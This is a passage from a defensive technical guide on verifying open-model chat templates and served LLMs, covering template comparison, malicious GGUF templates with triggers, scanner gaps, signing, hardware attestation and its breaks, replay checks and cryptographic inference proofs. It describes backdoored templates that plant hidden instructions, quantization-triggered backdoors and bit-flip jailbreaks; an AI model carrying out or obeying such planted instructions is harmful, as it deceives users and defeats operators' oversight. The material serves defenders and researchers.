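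The developer needs the original publisher's template for comparison, reached through the publisher's own website rather than by searching for the model's name. Publishers who release models in Safetensors format usually keep the template in a separate text file or in the tokenizer's configuration. If the publisher's template is identical to the one in the developer's model file, the template check is finished.

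A template is much harder to judge without the publisher's copy for comparison, because legitimate templates contain a lot of logic and many instructions. The ggml-org template checks whether each part of a message is text, an image or a video, and stops with an error if a system message contains an image. When the application offers tools, the template adds a long explanation of how to call them, including an instruction to "not tell the user about function calls" when no suitable function is available. A reviewer searching for instructions to hide something from the user would flag this harmless sentence. With the publisher's copy, the reviewer would see that the sentence was there from the start and could concentrate on what someone added later.

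### When a difference is harmless

Many templates differ from the publisher's for good reasons. Hodgkinson compared the templates that repositories displayed with those inside their GGUF files. The differences were generally in style or structure, or came from adapting a model to other server software. None showed an attempt to conceal anything.

| Difference | Possible harmless reason | What to check |
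|---|---|---|
| Spacing or comments | Someone reformatted the template | Whether both versions produce the same prompts |
| The whole template is older | The publisher corrected it after the conversion | Whether it matches an earlier commit |
| Different instructions for tools | The converter adapted it to other server software | Whether that software's documentation describes the format |
| A new sentence addressed to the model | Somebody added a safety rule or a default role | Who added it, and for what purpose |
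| A new condition that depends on the user's words | A command switches the model's reasoning on or off | What the template adds when the condition holds |

The last two rows deserve the most attention. Every malicious template described so far adds text, and those that contain a trigger also test what the user wrote. But defenders make such changes too. Pillar Security tested a hardened template that removes role markers from user messages and puts the remaining text inside explicit boundaries. The template and a safety-oriented system prompt together improved refusal of jailbreak attempts by an average of 12.5% across seven models. A comparison with the publisher's template would flag the hardened one every time. An operator who uses a custom template should review it once and then use the reviewed copy as the reference.

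### Rendering the same messages with both templates

If the texts differ, the developer can check whether the difference matters by rendering the same messages with both templates and comparing the prompts. Rendering needs no model and involves no random sampling, so even a one-character difference between the prompts comes from the templates.

For the refund assistant, the test set should include a request with the usual system message and policy passages, a request without a system message, a conversation of several turns, and a request with each kind of tool the application uses. Some templates insert the current date, so the developer has to render both templates with the clock set to the same date.

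The tool *ggufdoctor* automates the comparison. It renders a fixed set of conversations and reports where the GGUF file's prompts differ from those of the source model. It also runs each template in two engines, Jinja2 and llama.cpp's own, because the same template can produce different prompts in each. In its example run, it flags a template that cannot handle a newer message format. This too can be harmless, according to *ggufdoctor*, because older templates predate the format.

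Rendering the Mir2k templates with any test message would have exposed them, because they added their instruction to every conversation. The timdedid template changed the prompt only when a message contained "What is". A general set of test questions would probably include those words, but a set made up only of questions like "Can I refund it?" would not, so the tampered template and the original would have produced identical prompts.

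Adding test messages improves coverage of the template's behavior only slowly. A template with ten independent yes-or-no conditions has up to 1,024 combinations, and a condition that looks for a phrase can check for any phrase.

Unlike an API consumer, the developer can read the conditions written in the template. For each condition that the publisher's version does not contain, they can write a test message that satisfies it. With the timdedid template, a question containing "What is" would make the fake system instruction appear in the rendered prompt. Rendering is best used to find out what a known difference does, and it can't replace comparing the two texts.

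Sometimes the developer cannot compare the template texts. As NobodyWho explains, typical Ollama models use Go templates, while most publishers write theirs in Jinja2. The two can produce the same prompt without sharing a line. The developer then has to render the Go template and read its conditions one by one, or load the publisher's GGUF file in software that uses the file's template directly.

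### Checking again on the server

Even when the model file is approved, the prompt may not be, because the server may take its template from somewhere else, or someone may change the model after loading. In *Decentralized Threat*, the internet infrastructure company Akamai reports seeing attackers try the second method on a decoy server set up to look like an exposed Ollama installation. The attackers sent requests to the endpoint that creates models, and one request supplied its own template, meant to run code. Inspecting the files the operator had downloaded would not have revealed that template.

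The operator should compare the template that the running server reports with the approved one. If the server has an endpoint for rendering templates, the operator should also use it to render a few test messages. A scheduled program can repeat these checks after every restart and software update, and at intervals in between.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) goes further and recommends giving the server a reviewed template at startup, so that it ignores the one in the model file. This would have protected an operator from the templates in both Malspark campaigns, even without a pinned version. However, the operator then has to update the template by hand when a new version of the model needs a different one, or the model may perform badly for no obvious reason.

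As with token counts, these checks assume that the server reports truthfully, and confirming that takes evidence from the hardware.

### Why malware scanners miss these templates

Malware scanners look for code that could harm the computer, so they can catch templates that exploit CVE-2024-34359, the llama-cpp-python vulnerability that let a template run code on the server. Such a template must access Python's internals, so it contains words that no ordinary template needs. JFrog, a software security company, recommends extracting the template and searching it for these words. Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) examined the same vulnerability. A similar flaw, CVE-2026-5760, appeared in the model server SGLang in 2026.

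A template that only plants an instruction contains none of these words. The harm comes from what its text means to the model.

Fogel and colleagues made poisoned files that passed all of Hugging Face's scans. They explain that scanners on the major platforms focus on unsafe file formats, especially pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it, rather than on the meaning of the text stored with a model. Hugging Face's checks also missed the malicious tokenizer files that Wang and colleagues made for BadTemplate.

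Wang and colleagues then asked a language model to judge whether the templates were malicious, and it caught only a small fraction. It may have missed the rest because, out of context, BadTemplate's planted rule could be a legitimate instruction for a classification task. A judge that also had the publisher's template could check whether the rule was new, which is easier.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live Mir2k files, according to ThreatRoundup, even though the files contained a real trojan, which scanners ought to be better at finding. Düzgün partly explains why. One file had half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, compression had removed the patterns that scanners recognise.

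File size may have contributed. KIberblick reports that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to Hugging Face's documentation. One of the Mir2k models has 9 billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each. But a higher limit would not have helped with the timdedid models, which contained no program to detect.

### Three surveys of public models

Three surveys in 2026 looked for malicious templates across Hugging Face. Hodgkinson covered the GGUF models listed in January and found none. *Canary*, a project that checks templates without running them, reports 24 dangerous templates. Malspark scanned the whole hub on November 26 and found the five models from Mir2k and timdedid.

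| | Hodgkinson (Splunk) | *Canary* | Düzgün (Malspark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 156,838 GGUF models | About 185,000 GGUF models, with over 130,000 templates | 3,273,389 repositories of all kinds |
| Method | Grouped duplicates, then a person reviewed about 50 templates | Fixed rules applied to each template's logical structure | Automated analysis of templates and of data after the weights |
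| Result | None malicious | 24 dangerous templates: 20 that run code and 4 that manipulate answers | 5 malicious models from two accounts |

The size of Malspark's survey is somewhat misleading. Faisal reports that only 226,310 of its 3.27 million repositories contained GGUF models, which is not much more than the other two surveys covered. But the survey also looked at templates in other formats, and ThreatRoundup puts the total at 572,184.

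Splunk's method could miss a malicious template that its grouping left out. Hodgkinson reduced the data to about 1,200 distinct records, then to roughly 50 templates worth reading. Three months later, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face. They may have counted differently from Splunk, but a malicious template could have been among the many that no one at Splunk read. Hodgkinson cautiously called the attack plausible but "currently unexploited".

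*Canary* searches the structure of every template for combinations such as a condition on the user's words followed by an added instruction. This avoids the main weakness of test messages, which depend on guessing the trigger. The clearest of its four manipulative templates inserts a link into the conversation and tells the model not to mention the hidden instructions.

*Canary* is less clear about what its findings mean. It reports "24 malicious templates" and no false positives, but also calls its results risk indicators that don't prove a model is malicious. The template with the link comes from a repository whose name begins with "test", which suggests an experiment rather than an attack. The lack of false positives also doesn't show how many dangerous templates the rules missed.

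Malspark has the strongest evidence of real attacks, because it found working malware and templates designed to start it. Template surveys like this can go out of date quickly. Mir2k made its templates malicious on the day of the scan, so a survey a day earlier would have counted three malicious models instead of five, and one a week earlier would have found none of the five.

Five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories is one in about 45,000, but that would be a fair estimate of a developer's risk only if developers chose models at random. KIberblick notes that all five repositories advertised models with their restrictions removed. Mir2k was a new account that had also created twelve empty repositories, named after expected models that did not yet exist. A developer who uses files from a model's original publisher faces a much lower risk from this kind of attacker than one who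 searches for an uncensored version and takes the first result.

### Who should do the checking

Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and removes malicious models after learning of them, but in practice it leaves users to decide whether a template is trustworthy. KIberblick advises readers that trusting the platform is not enough, because strangers can upload models there, and that they also need to trust the particular publisher.

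Relying on removal leaves people exposed until the models are taken down. Downloads of the five models rose from 2,428 on November 27, when Malspark published its report, to 2,807 before Hugging Face had removed all of them, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. Some of the 379 additional downloads may have come from researchers. Taking down a repository also does not affect copies that people already have, or the one on Ollama.

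Infosecurity Magazine reports that Bitdefender, the security company that discovered the Android campaign, accused Hugging Face of not checking uploads well enough. But Hugging Face hosts millions of repositories and can't easily tell a harmful customisation from a useful one, because it doesn't know what each template is supposed to do, as the template's operator does.

Every template on the hub, though, could feasibly be reviewed. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across more than 1.8 million files. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take one person about 520 hours, or three months of full-time work. After that, only new templates would need a review. The hub could also show users how a template differs from that of the declared base model, and warn them when an update changes the template but not the weights. Honest publishers make such updates to fix mistakes,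 so a warning would be more suitable than a ban. This warning would have appeared on both Mir2k models on November 26.

Every careful user has to repeat the same comparison, and less careful users rely on download counts. Pillar Security argues that the difficulty is practical rather than technical, since anyone who reads a template can spot added conditions, but people don't yet treat templates as code that affects security.

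### What a digest, a signature and a provenance record establish

A matching digest shows that a file is identical to the one originally hashed. If the publisher posts the digest on the file's download page, an attacker who takes over that page can replace both the file and the digest.

A digital signature prevents this. The publisher computes the digest *H*(*f*) of the file *f* and signs it with a private key:

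*s* = Sign(*k*<sub>private</sub>, *H*(*f*))

An attacker who replaces the file can't sign the replacement without the private key. The user checks the signature *s* with the matching public key, and has to get that public key, or the signer's identity, from somewhere other than the download page.

A signature would not have stopped Mir2k, because the account's owner made the changes and could have signed both versions. A signature identifies who approved a file but doesn't show whether that person is honest. It would still have helped developers whose servers accept only models signed by publishers they have chosen.

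OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, is a specification and tool for signing models. The tool computes a digest of each file in the model's folder, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature covers the chat template if it is in one of those files, either as separate text or inside a GGUF file. It doesn't cover a template that the operator supplies at startup or one built into the server software.

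A provenance record describes how a file was made. It typically lists the source files and their digests, the program that processed them, and the digest of the result. The build system usually signs the record. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines increasingly strict requirements for these records. The first level of its build track requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the build process.

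An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, training data and software. It can also list the chat template with its own digest, but whoever compiles the bill has to think to include it.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | The file is identical to an earlier one | Who made it and whether it is safe |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved this exact file | Whether the signer is honest and checked the template |
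| Provenance record | Which sources and process produced the file, according to the build system | Whether the sources were safe |
| AI bill of materials | Which components its author declares | Whether the list is complete and correct |

Few of these records are available for templates. According to Fogel and colleagues, guarantees of where templates come from were still largely absent in 2026, and the open-model ecosystem had no equivalent to what SLSA provides for ordinary software. Signing a GGUF file automatically covers the template inside it. The obstacle is that most people who run open models use files converted by someone other than the developer, and the developer's signature doesn't carry over to those files.

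### When a third party converts a signed model

Suppose a developer releases a signed model at full precision, and a volunteer converts it to a 4-bit GGUF file for the retailer's hardware. The conversion changes the stored weights and copies the template into the new file. The developer's signature is still valid for the original files but not for the GGUF file, which has a different digest.

The volunteer can sign the new file to prove which volunteer made it, but the retailer then has to trust both the developer and the volunteer. A provenance record from an independent build service would be better, because it could link the digest of the signed original to the digest of the GGUF file and include the converter and settings used.

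Even without such a record, the retailer can check the template, because conversion normally copies its text unchanged. The retailer can verify the signature on the original, then compare the original's template with the one in the GGUF file. The volunteer needs to explain any difference.

The weights need more work. The retailer can repeat the conversion with the same software version and settings and compare the results:

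*G* = *C*(*θ*, *T*, *σ*)

Here *C* is the converter, *θ* the original weights, *T* the template, *σ* the settings and *G* the resulting file. If the retailer's file has the same digest as the volunteer's, the volunteer added nothing. If the digests differ, the cause may be trivial, such as a different name in the metadata, so the retailer should compare the weights and the template separately. Some conversions also use sample text to decide how to round the weights, and the retailer can't reproduce those without the same sample. Often it would be simpler for the retailer to convert the signed original itself and use the result.

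Someone who converts a model honestly can still produce a harmful one if the original developer, or someone who tampered with the model before it was signed, planned for it. *Mind the Gap* demonstrated this with GGUF quantization. Quantization rounds the weights, so many different original values become the same rounded value. If it rounded to one decimal place, for instance, 0.26 and 0.34 would both become 0.3. An attacker can therefore choose original weights that produce a well-behaved model at full precision but a malicious one after rounding.

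The attack worked on three language models and nine types of GGUF quantization. *Mind the Gap* reports differences of 88.7% for writing insecure code, 85.0% for inserting content chosen by the attacker and 30.1% for refusing harmless requests. Every record in the retailer's chain could still be valid. The signature would match the original, the provenance record would describe the conversion correctly, and repeating the conversion would give the same file. Scans and behavioural tests of the original would be of little use because the harmful behaviour appears only after rounding. The retailer has to run them on the quantized file that its server will load.

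## Verifying the model that is running

An approved model file on disk doesn't show that a remote server loaded it, kept it unchanged or used it for a particular answer. For example, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes an attack called Sleepy Pickles, which swaps a model's weights when a program loads it from disk into memory.

A customer who doesn't control the server can get better evidence from the machine's hardware, from someone who repeats the computation, or from a mathematical proof that comes with the answer.

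### How attestation works

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the machine's operator. As Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains, a TEE can produce a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. A typical design has four steps:

1. When the machine starts, each piece of software computes the digest of the next piece before running it. The processor adds this digest to a protected register: *R*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*R*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *H*(*c*)), where *H* computes a digest, *c* is the next piece of software and ‖ joins two values. Software can add to the register but can't set it, so the final value depends on every piece and on their order.
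2. The client sends a random number *n*. The processor returns *q* = Sign(*k*, *R* ‖ *n* ‖ *H*(*K*)), signed with a key *k* that is supposed to stay inside the chip. *K* is a public key that the server generated inside the TEE.
3. The client checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate. It also checks that *n* is its own number, which rules out an old statement, and that *R* equals the value published for the approved software.
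4. The client encrypts its request so that only the holder of the private key matching *K* can read it.

Without the last step, a relay could pass on a genuine attestation from an intact server and then send the refund question to a different one.

A matching *R* shows that the machine started the software somebody published, not that the software is safe, so outsiders also need to be able to inspect that software and compute *R* themselves.

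### What the measurement covers

The register contains only what the designers chose to measure. Suppose a provider runs Ollama in a TEE and measures the operating system, Ollama and the model file at start-up. On Monday the retailer checks the attestation, and it matches. On Tuesday someone uses a management endpoint to add a sentence about refunds to the chat template. Ollama is working as designed, its program code hasn't changed, and nothing adds a new measurement to the register. On Wednesday the retailer asks for a new attestation and receives a correctly signed one with the same *R* as Monday's.

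In this design, a restart would reveal the change because the server would measure the altered model. If the provider measured only the software, a restart wouldn't reveal it.

| Change | Only the software is measured | Software and model files are measured at start-up | Every later change is measured too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified server program | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Different weights loaded at start-up | Missed | Detected | Detected |
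| Template rewritten while the server runs | Missed | Detected only after a restart | Detected |
| Adapter replaced while the server runs | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Bits changed directly in memory | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Start-up options belong in the measurement as well, since a single option can point vLLM to another template.

Measuring every change means the client must judge a new value whenever the operator makes a legitimate change. A simpler design is to build a server without any endpoint that can alter the model, and to measure that server together with its weights, template and options. The client then needs to approve only one value, and the template can't change without a restart. This design would have stopped Tuesday's change.

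### Services that use attestation

Apple built *Private Cloud Compute* for requests that need larger models than its devices can run. According to a passage from Apple's security guide reproduced by ConductAtlas, each server has a separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, which verifies the software during start-up and attests to the server's software and configuration. The user's device makes its request readable only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public log, as Apple explains in a text reposted on ComputerBase. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that the log is append-only, so Apple shouldn't be able to remove a release unnoticed.

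Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outside researchers inspect the releases, check that the log is consistent, download the software and run it on a Mac with demonstration models. This is much more than most providers offer. But running a demonstration model doesn't show which weights Apple uses to answer real requests, so researchers must still find out whether the logged release also determines the production model and its template. Trail of Bits reported in 2024 that the cryptographer Matthew Green found it unclear which machine-learning code Apple would release.

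Settings that can change at runtime need the same attention. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Apple's design provides no way to widen privileged access while a server is running. But the contents list of Apple's guide, which ConductAtlas also reproduces, includes an appendix on services whose configuration can be updated at runtime. Many such settings are harmless, but a reviewer would want to know whether any affect the prompt.

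noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes a description of Google's Private AI Compute service in which each machine's attestation has to match "internal reference values". If only Google knows these values, the check protects Google's system against an altered machine, but customers have to trust Google to make the comparison.

In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published what they called a sketch of early research. In their scheme, a security chip measures every stage of start-up, and a separate server releases keys only if the measurements match. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the work as a way to protect model weights and users' data. The scheme limits which machines can decrypt the weights, but it doesn't necessarily give customers any evidence about the template.

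A retailer that runs an open model on rented hardware can get stronger evidence of which model is running. It can prepare the whole virtual machine itself, including the server software, weights and template, and use confidential computing to check that the cloud provider started exactly that machine. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, NVIDIA's H100 was available with confidential computing from 2023, and Google announced a cloud service using it in May 2025.

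### Attacks on the hardware

This verification depends on the signing key staying in the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to place a small device between the processor and its memory and record the traffic.

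The traffic is encrypted, but SC Media explains that Intel and AMD use a deterministic method. The same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5 and so reaches the processors' newest protections, according to another report by SecurityWeek.

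NVIDIA's GPU attestation is affected too, because it relies on a protected virtual machine on the Intel or AMD processor. The researchers showed that an attacker with stolen keys could run AI workloads without any TEE protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. All four of the retailer's steps would appear to succeed, with the expected *R* and a valid signature, even though the server was running a different template or different weights.

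The equipment costs about $1,000, according to Unmitigated Risk. Schneier says the attack takes three minutes and also requires compromising the operating system's kernel. A remote intruder would find physical access hard to get, but the company operating the data centre already has it. Attestation is therefore better evidence against tampering by intruders than against tampering by a dishonest provider that owns the machines. Renting the servers from an independent company would help, since the model provider and that company would then have to collude.

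SC Media reports that Intel and AMD published advisories but don't plan to issue mitigations. NVIDIA's description of H100 confidential computing already excluded "sophisticated physical attacks", noze points out. The vendors don't promise that these products prevent physical attacks, so customers shouldn't expect a software update to solve the problem.

Some attacks need no physical access. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software-based attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's SEV-SNP. In February 2025, Google found a flaw that let someone load malicious microcode (the processor's internal instructions) on the same system. Vendors can fix flaws like these with updates, so a client should also check the firmware version in the attestation and reject outdated versions.

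### Repeating the computation

Someone who has the weights can check an answer without trusting the server's hardware by running the model again. Simply comparing the two answers is unreliable, because small numerical differences can change the output. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B on the same input, with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs.

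Token-DiFR checks a provider's answer without generating a new one. The verifier feeds the prompt and the answer to a reference copy of the model in a single pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating text. This gives the scores at every position, and the verifier then works out which token the provider should have chosen at each.

This is possible because servers such as vLLM sample in a repeatable way. They add random noise to each token's score and choose the highest total:

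*u<sub>i</sub>* = *z<sub>i</sub>* + *τg<sub>i</sub>*

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*, *τ* the temperature and *g<sub>i</sub>* the noise. If the verifier knows the seed of the random number generator, it can reproduce the noise exactly. For each token it computes

*δ* = *u*<sub>expected</sub> − *u*<sub>received</sub>

which is zero if the provider returned the token with the highest total. Suppose the answer has reached the number of days, and the verifier's totals are 14.2 for "30" and 9.1 for "60". If the provider returned "60", the gap is 5.1.

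An honest provider would very rarely produce a gap that large. With Llama 3.1 8B on matching hardware, only one in 1,000 tokens from an honest provider had a gap above 0.12, and one in 100,000 had a gap above 4.28. If an honest provider generated 10,000 refund answers of 50 tokens each in a week, about five tokens would have gaps above 4.28, few enough for a person to look at.

Karvonen and colleagues mostly averaged the gaps over many tokens to find faults that affect a whole service. The table shows the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

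| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored attention values reduced to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

An average can hide a rare fault. On the same model, Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that chose randomly between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. The average gap did not reveal the bug, but a score that used only the largest gaps separated faulty from correct batches perfectly at 10,000 tokens, even with false alarms limited to 1%. Detecting a backdoor that occasionally changes one number in an answer calls for the same approach.

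### Checking the model's internal values

TOPLOC, another method from 2025, compares activations instead of tokens. The provider records the positions and sizes of the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden layer, and the verifier recomputes them. The TOPLOC paper reports no false positives or false negatives in tests with altered models, prompts and precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold misses smaller deviations such as quantization.

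Activation-DiFR compresses the activations with a random projection. It detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. To detect 8-bit attention values equally well in Llama 3.1 8B, it needed 0.31 bytes of extra data per token, while TOPLOC needed 0.63.

Neither activation method proves that the model wrote the answer. A provider could write any text, run the genuine model over it and report the correct activations. The false sentence about 60 days would therefore pass. Token-DiFR would catch it by checking whether its tokens are the ones the model should have chosen.

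### What the verifier has to supply

All these methods can detect a changed template, provided the verifier builds the replay prompt itself by rendering the application's original messages with the reference template. If the server added an instruction, the model's original prompt was different from the replay prompt, so its outputs and activations will usually differ from the replay's. If the verifier uses the rendered prompt from the server's log, the replay will include the attacker's instruction and won't reveal the change.

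An audit of public services shows that the method is sensitive to templates. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the reference. Those from Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, and both providers used an older template format with an older system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably explains much of the divergence but didn't separate it from other causes. The difference came from configuration, not an attack, but a sentence planted in the template would also have changed the prompt.

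The retailer can replay real requests at normal temperatures only if the provider lets customers set the seed and discloses how it samples. Requests at temperature zero don't need a seed, but a dishonest provider could run the genuine model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

Several proposals try to prevent such selective cheating by making the provider commit to something before it knows about the check. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) has the provider commit to a record of the model's internal features before the verifier's query arrives. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals its identity only after receiving the answer. By then the server has committed to the scores behind each choice, which takes about 1 KB per token. The auditor can then demand a proof that the scores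 came from the model the provider committed to.

Customers of a closed model can't replay its answers because, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, they don't have the weights, the full prompt or the seed.

### Cryptographic proofs of an answer

With a cryptographic proof, a customer can check the computation without having the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights *W*, a short value that works much like a digest. With each answer *y* it then supplies a proof that

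*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *F* is the model's computation, *x* the prompt and *r* the random seed. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves this for every token of an answer, including the sampling and the point at which the answer stops. Its error bound for false proofs is 2<sup>−103</sup>, far below that of any statistical test.

*F* has to give exactly the same result every time, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic doesn't. Sable therefore converts the model to integer arithmetic, which makes it slightly worse. For Qwen2.5-32B, the converted model's most likely token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. On two Qwen3 models, the conversion changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at most 1.6 points. The provider also has to serve the converted model, because a proof about one model doesn't cover an answer from the other.

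Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a similar system, on November 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports its overhead. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a third approach, which saves work by proving only part of the computation.

| | Sable | FlashProve | *Seal, Then Sample* |
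|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | Llama-2-70B |
| What the proof covers | The whole answer | One token per request in the main benchmark | 5 of 163 parts of the computation |
| Proving speed | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second on one GPU | One run in 1,259 seconds on CPUs |
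| Proof size | 134.8 MiB | 18.78 MB | 4.34 MiB |
| Time to check | 19 seconds | 17 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes | No |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. The baselines differ because Solberg compared Sable with its own integer server and Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that proving takes about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across published systems.

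*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper proposes a lighter protocol that commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds and takes 12 milliseconds to check, but it relies on measured differences between models' internal values as well as on cryptography.

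Solberg estimates that a Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Proving all 10,000 of the retailer's weekly answers would cost at most $640, and probably less, since the requests are shorter. The retailer could also demand proofs for a random 1% of answers, as long as the provider can't predict which ones. The larger obstacle is that Sable suits only open models, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. After about 20,000 proofs, a closed model's weights would leak.

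FlashProve hides the weights but handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), so the refund assistant's 1,200-token prompt wouldn't fit. It also assumes integer arithmetic and no random sampling. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary server running the same model matched the integer version's first choice at every position. A strict check would therefore reject genuine replies. Accepting some deviations would avoid this but give a tamperer more room.

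Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short. This could matter to the retailer, because "You can refund the kettle, but only with a receipt" would still verify if it were cut off before the comma.

### Do the proofs cover the template?

Sable's proof covers the rendered prompt, because *x* is part of the statement, but it doesn't cover the program that produced it. If the retailer renders its messages with the reference template and checks the proof against the result, any added instruction will make the check fail. This works even if the template adds the instruction only when a trigger appears, because the check applies to the request containing the trigger. But a retailer that lets the server supply *x* can receive a valid proof for a poisoned prompt.

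A provider that keeps its system prompt secret can't let customers build *x*. Song's FlashProve-Next addresses this by committing to the templates, hidden prompts, tokenizer and sampling rule along with the weights, and checking those smaller components in full in every proof. A template rewritten after publication would no longer match the commitment. Customers still can't read the template, so one that already contained a backdoor when the provider committed to it would pass every time. *Seal, Then Sample* leaves more to the operator, because its digests cover only the main weights and some scaling data. Lim and Yong write that a separate registry has to fix the tokenizer version and the rules for choosing tokens.

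Partial proofs can easily miss a small change to the weights. If someone edited a few neurons in one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model in Lim and Yong's test, only the part containing that layer would violate the commitment, because the later parts would process its altered output correctly. The test always proved the two parts next to the prompt and the answer, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. Each audit therefore has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of checking the edited part, and it takes 160 independent audits to raise that chance to 95%. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, as long as the edit slightly changes the layer's output on ordinary requests.

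The random choice of which parts to check also has to come from outside the server. If the server can derive the choice from its own commitment, it can keep making new commitments until the choice misses the altered part. On GPT-2, each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds.

FlashProve-Next also uses sampling, and Song designed it to catch providers that save money. At the default settings, just under half of the computation or of the generated tokens can be wrong in every response without violating the guarantee. A cheaper model would exceed that limit, but a neuron edit or a single changed number would not, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee. Lowering the permitted error from 50% to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the work of proving by about 6.6. FlashProve-Next is therefore strong evidence about the template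 but weak evidence about the weights when the attack targets the refund limit.

### Weights that change in memory

Weights can also change after the server has loaded them correctly, without anyone using the server's software. Repeatedly reading certain rows of a memory chip can disturb neighbouring rows and flip bits in them, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar at the University of Toronto demonstrated it on a GPU for the first time, producing eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000 with an attack named GPUHammer. The attacker must run a program on the same GPU as the victim but doesn't need access to the model.

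Flipping one bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. A 16-bit floating-point number stores its exponent in five bits, and the highest is 0 for a typical small weight. Changing that bit to 1 multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and overwhelms everything it is added to.

Operators would soon notice if a model stopped working, so a subtler attack has to flip particular bits. In *PrisonBreak* (2024), Coalson and colleagues found that 5 to 25 chosen flips could make language models comply with requests they normally refuse. But an attacker can't freely choose which bits Rowhammer will flip, so they have to get the right weights into the vulnerable places in memory. Making the refund assistant give one false limit, only for kettles, would probably take many more precise changes, and rewriting the template would be far easier.

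The main defence against flipped bits is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits with each block of data. It typically corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two, but it can miss three or more. After the GPUHammer attack, NVIDIA advised customers to turn ECC on. On the A6000, this slows inference by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory. Operators can also avoid sharing a GPU with customers they don't trust, since GPUHammer requires access to the same GPU.

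Rehashing the weights in GPU memory covers a wider range of changes, including flipped bits and weights that an intruder has overwritten. The operator computes a digest immediately after loading an approved file, then repeats this at intervals and compares each new digest with the first. The file's own digest may not work as the reference, because servers often rearrange weights when loading them. Hashing the file on disk again would miss changes made only in memory.

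If the operator rehashes the weights every hour, the server could run altered weights for up to an hour before anyone noticed, and an attacker who restored the originals before the next check would escape detection. An attacker who controls the server could also replace the program that computes the digests, so attestation should cover that program too. The template is normally in the server's ordinary memory rather than the GPU's, so the operator has to check it separately.
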